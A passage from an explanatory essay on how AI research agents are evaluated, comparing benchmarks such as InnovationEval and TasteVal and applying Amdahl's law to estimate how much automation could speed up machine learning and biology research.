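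InnovationEval shows that a score isn't enough, because an agent can learn from it that a method has failed but not what to try next. The standard was also higher than in the two successful tests. Chen and colleagues compared agents with a few hours of human work, and TasteVal compared them with a few days. Epoch AI compared them with a finished method that had proved good enough to publish. Agents may therefore beat people over a short period and still fall well short of what a research team can do in months.

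TasteVal's results fit poorly with the theory that agents are good at engineering and bad at judgement. Opus 5.5 did no programming in that test, yet it chose experiments more efficiently than the experts. Its judgement may be better than that of the older model used in the shadow evaluations. But the tasks were also more forgiving. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to check and to give quick feedback, so a poor choice of experiment would soon show up in the score. Running Opus 5.5 on the shadow evaluation questions would help separate these explanations.

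The difference between model generations cannot explain everything, because Fable 5.1 took both TasteVal and the later version of InnovationEval. On seven TasteVal tasks, it did about as well as the best experts or somewhat better, with a multiplier of 1.68 (interval 0.76 to 3.81). The same model could not get SDPO to work, even though it probably knew the method.

Scoring may also matter earlier, when developers train the models. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, point out that developers have trained existing agents heavily on well-specified problems. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on the less definite task of reproducing a figure removed from a paper. A language model graded each attempt with a detailed scoring guide that covered the experiment's design and honesty as well as the figure.

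Faraday was trained on machine learning papers, but did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of test tasks from papers that applied AI to other sciences. It could use GPT-5.5 to write code, so its own contribution was mainly to direct the work. If training can improve this kind of judgement, the failures in the shadow evaluations may reflect how developers have trained agents so far rather than a permanent limit. However, reproducing a published figure is easier to grade than answering a new question, because a correct answer already exists.

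A good score may also have little scientific importance. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, using 18 models and lasting up to eight days, in which agents took on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The company has no strong conviction that methods from such a contest would work in real model training. Some do, such as Muon, a training algorithm from the same contest that was later used to train large models, including Kimi K2. The contest score measured only the result on the small model, so people had to use Muon elsewhere to find out whether it mattered.

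### Why a workshop paper and a drug candidate have no common scale

The best-known AI scientist results in machine learning and biology are hard to compare because they rest on different kinds of evidence. The AI Scientist wrote a paper that scored 6.33 out of 10, high enough for a machine learning workshop, but that score reflects the opinions of three reviewers who missed a serious fault in the experiment. Robin proposed ripasudil, which increased phagocytosis in retinal cells, measured as a 1.75-fold increase in brightness. The review score can't be converted into a change in brightness, and neither number measures how much the result matters.

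The survey *AutoResearch AI* proposes judging automated research on novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (a record of where each claim came from). Even with accurate scores, one result would be clearly better than another only if it were at least as good on all five. Ripasudil has stronger evidence of a real effect, while the workshop paper has a more complete record, because the code and logs contain every step. Experts dispute how new the drug idea was, and its impact will remain unknown until someone tests it in patients. Any overall ranking would depend on how much weight each criterion gets.

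The ranking also depends on the criterion. The workshop paper ranks higher for how independently a system can work, because people did all of Robin's laboratory work, but ripasudil ranks higher for whether the system helped to find something that works in a laboratory.

Giving agents in both fields the same kind of test would allow a fairer comparison. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similarly designed study of the natural sciences, but it used published papers and graders who had not written them, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the two machine learning cases.

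### Why an easy start does not determine the eventual gain

Suppose that researchers could agree on what counts as a good result. The field that was easiest to enter might still gain less from automation in the end. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the shadow evaluations, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. It says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow:

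overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original working time that software takes over, and s is how many times faster the software does that work.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that field A is easy to enter. Software takes over half of the work and does it 100 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2.0

Field B takes years longer to automate, but software eventually takes over 80% of its work and does it 10 times faster:

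1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Field B speeds up more, although its software is slower. Field A can speed up by at most a factor of 2, because people still do half of the original work at the old speed. If checking the software's results takes people in field A a tenth of the original project time, the speedup falls to 1 ÷ 0.605, or about 1.7.

Nobody has good estimates of p and s for machine learning or biology. Epoch AI has divided the research of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each, from 0 to 5. These ratings are a useful start, but estimating p would also require knowing how much time people spend on each task. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects at AI companies. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and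 results to pursue.

The remaining work also differs between fields. In biology, much of it is growing cells and running tests. In machine learning, it includes deciding what to study and, for work on the largest models, waiting for expensive training runs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress where software can verify success, as in making existing AI systems more efficient, but they doubt this will speed up AI research as a whole. They acknowledge that their position in this debate was well known before the study.

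The formula also assumes that researchers use automation to finish the same project sooner. They may instead use it to try more ideas, as Chen and colleagues did when they tried about 150 methods for each behaviour. How much that helps depends on how easily they can tell the good ideas from the bad ones.
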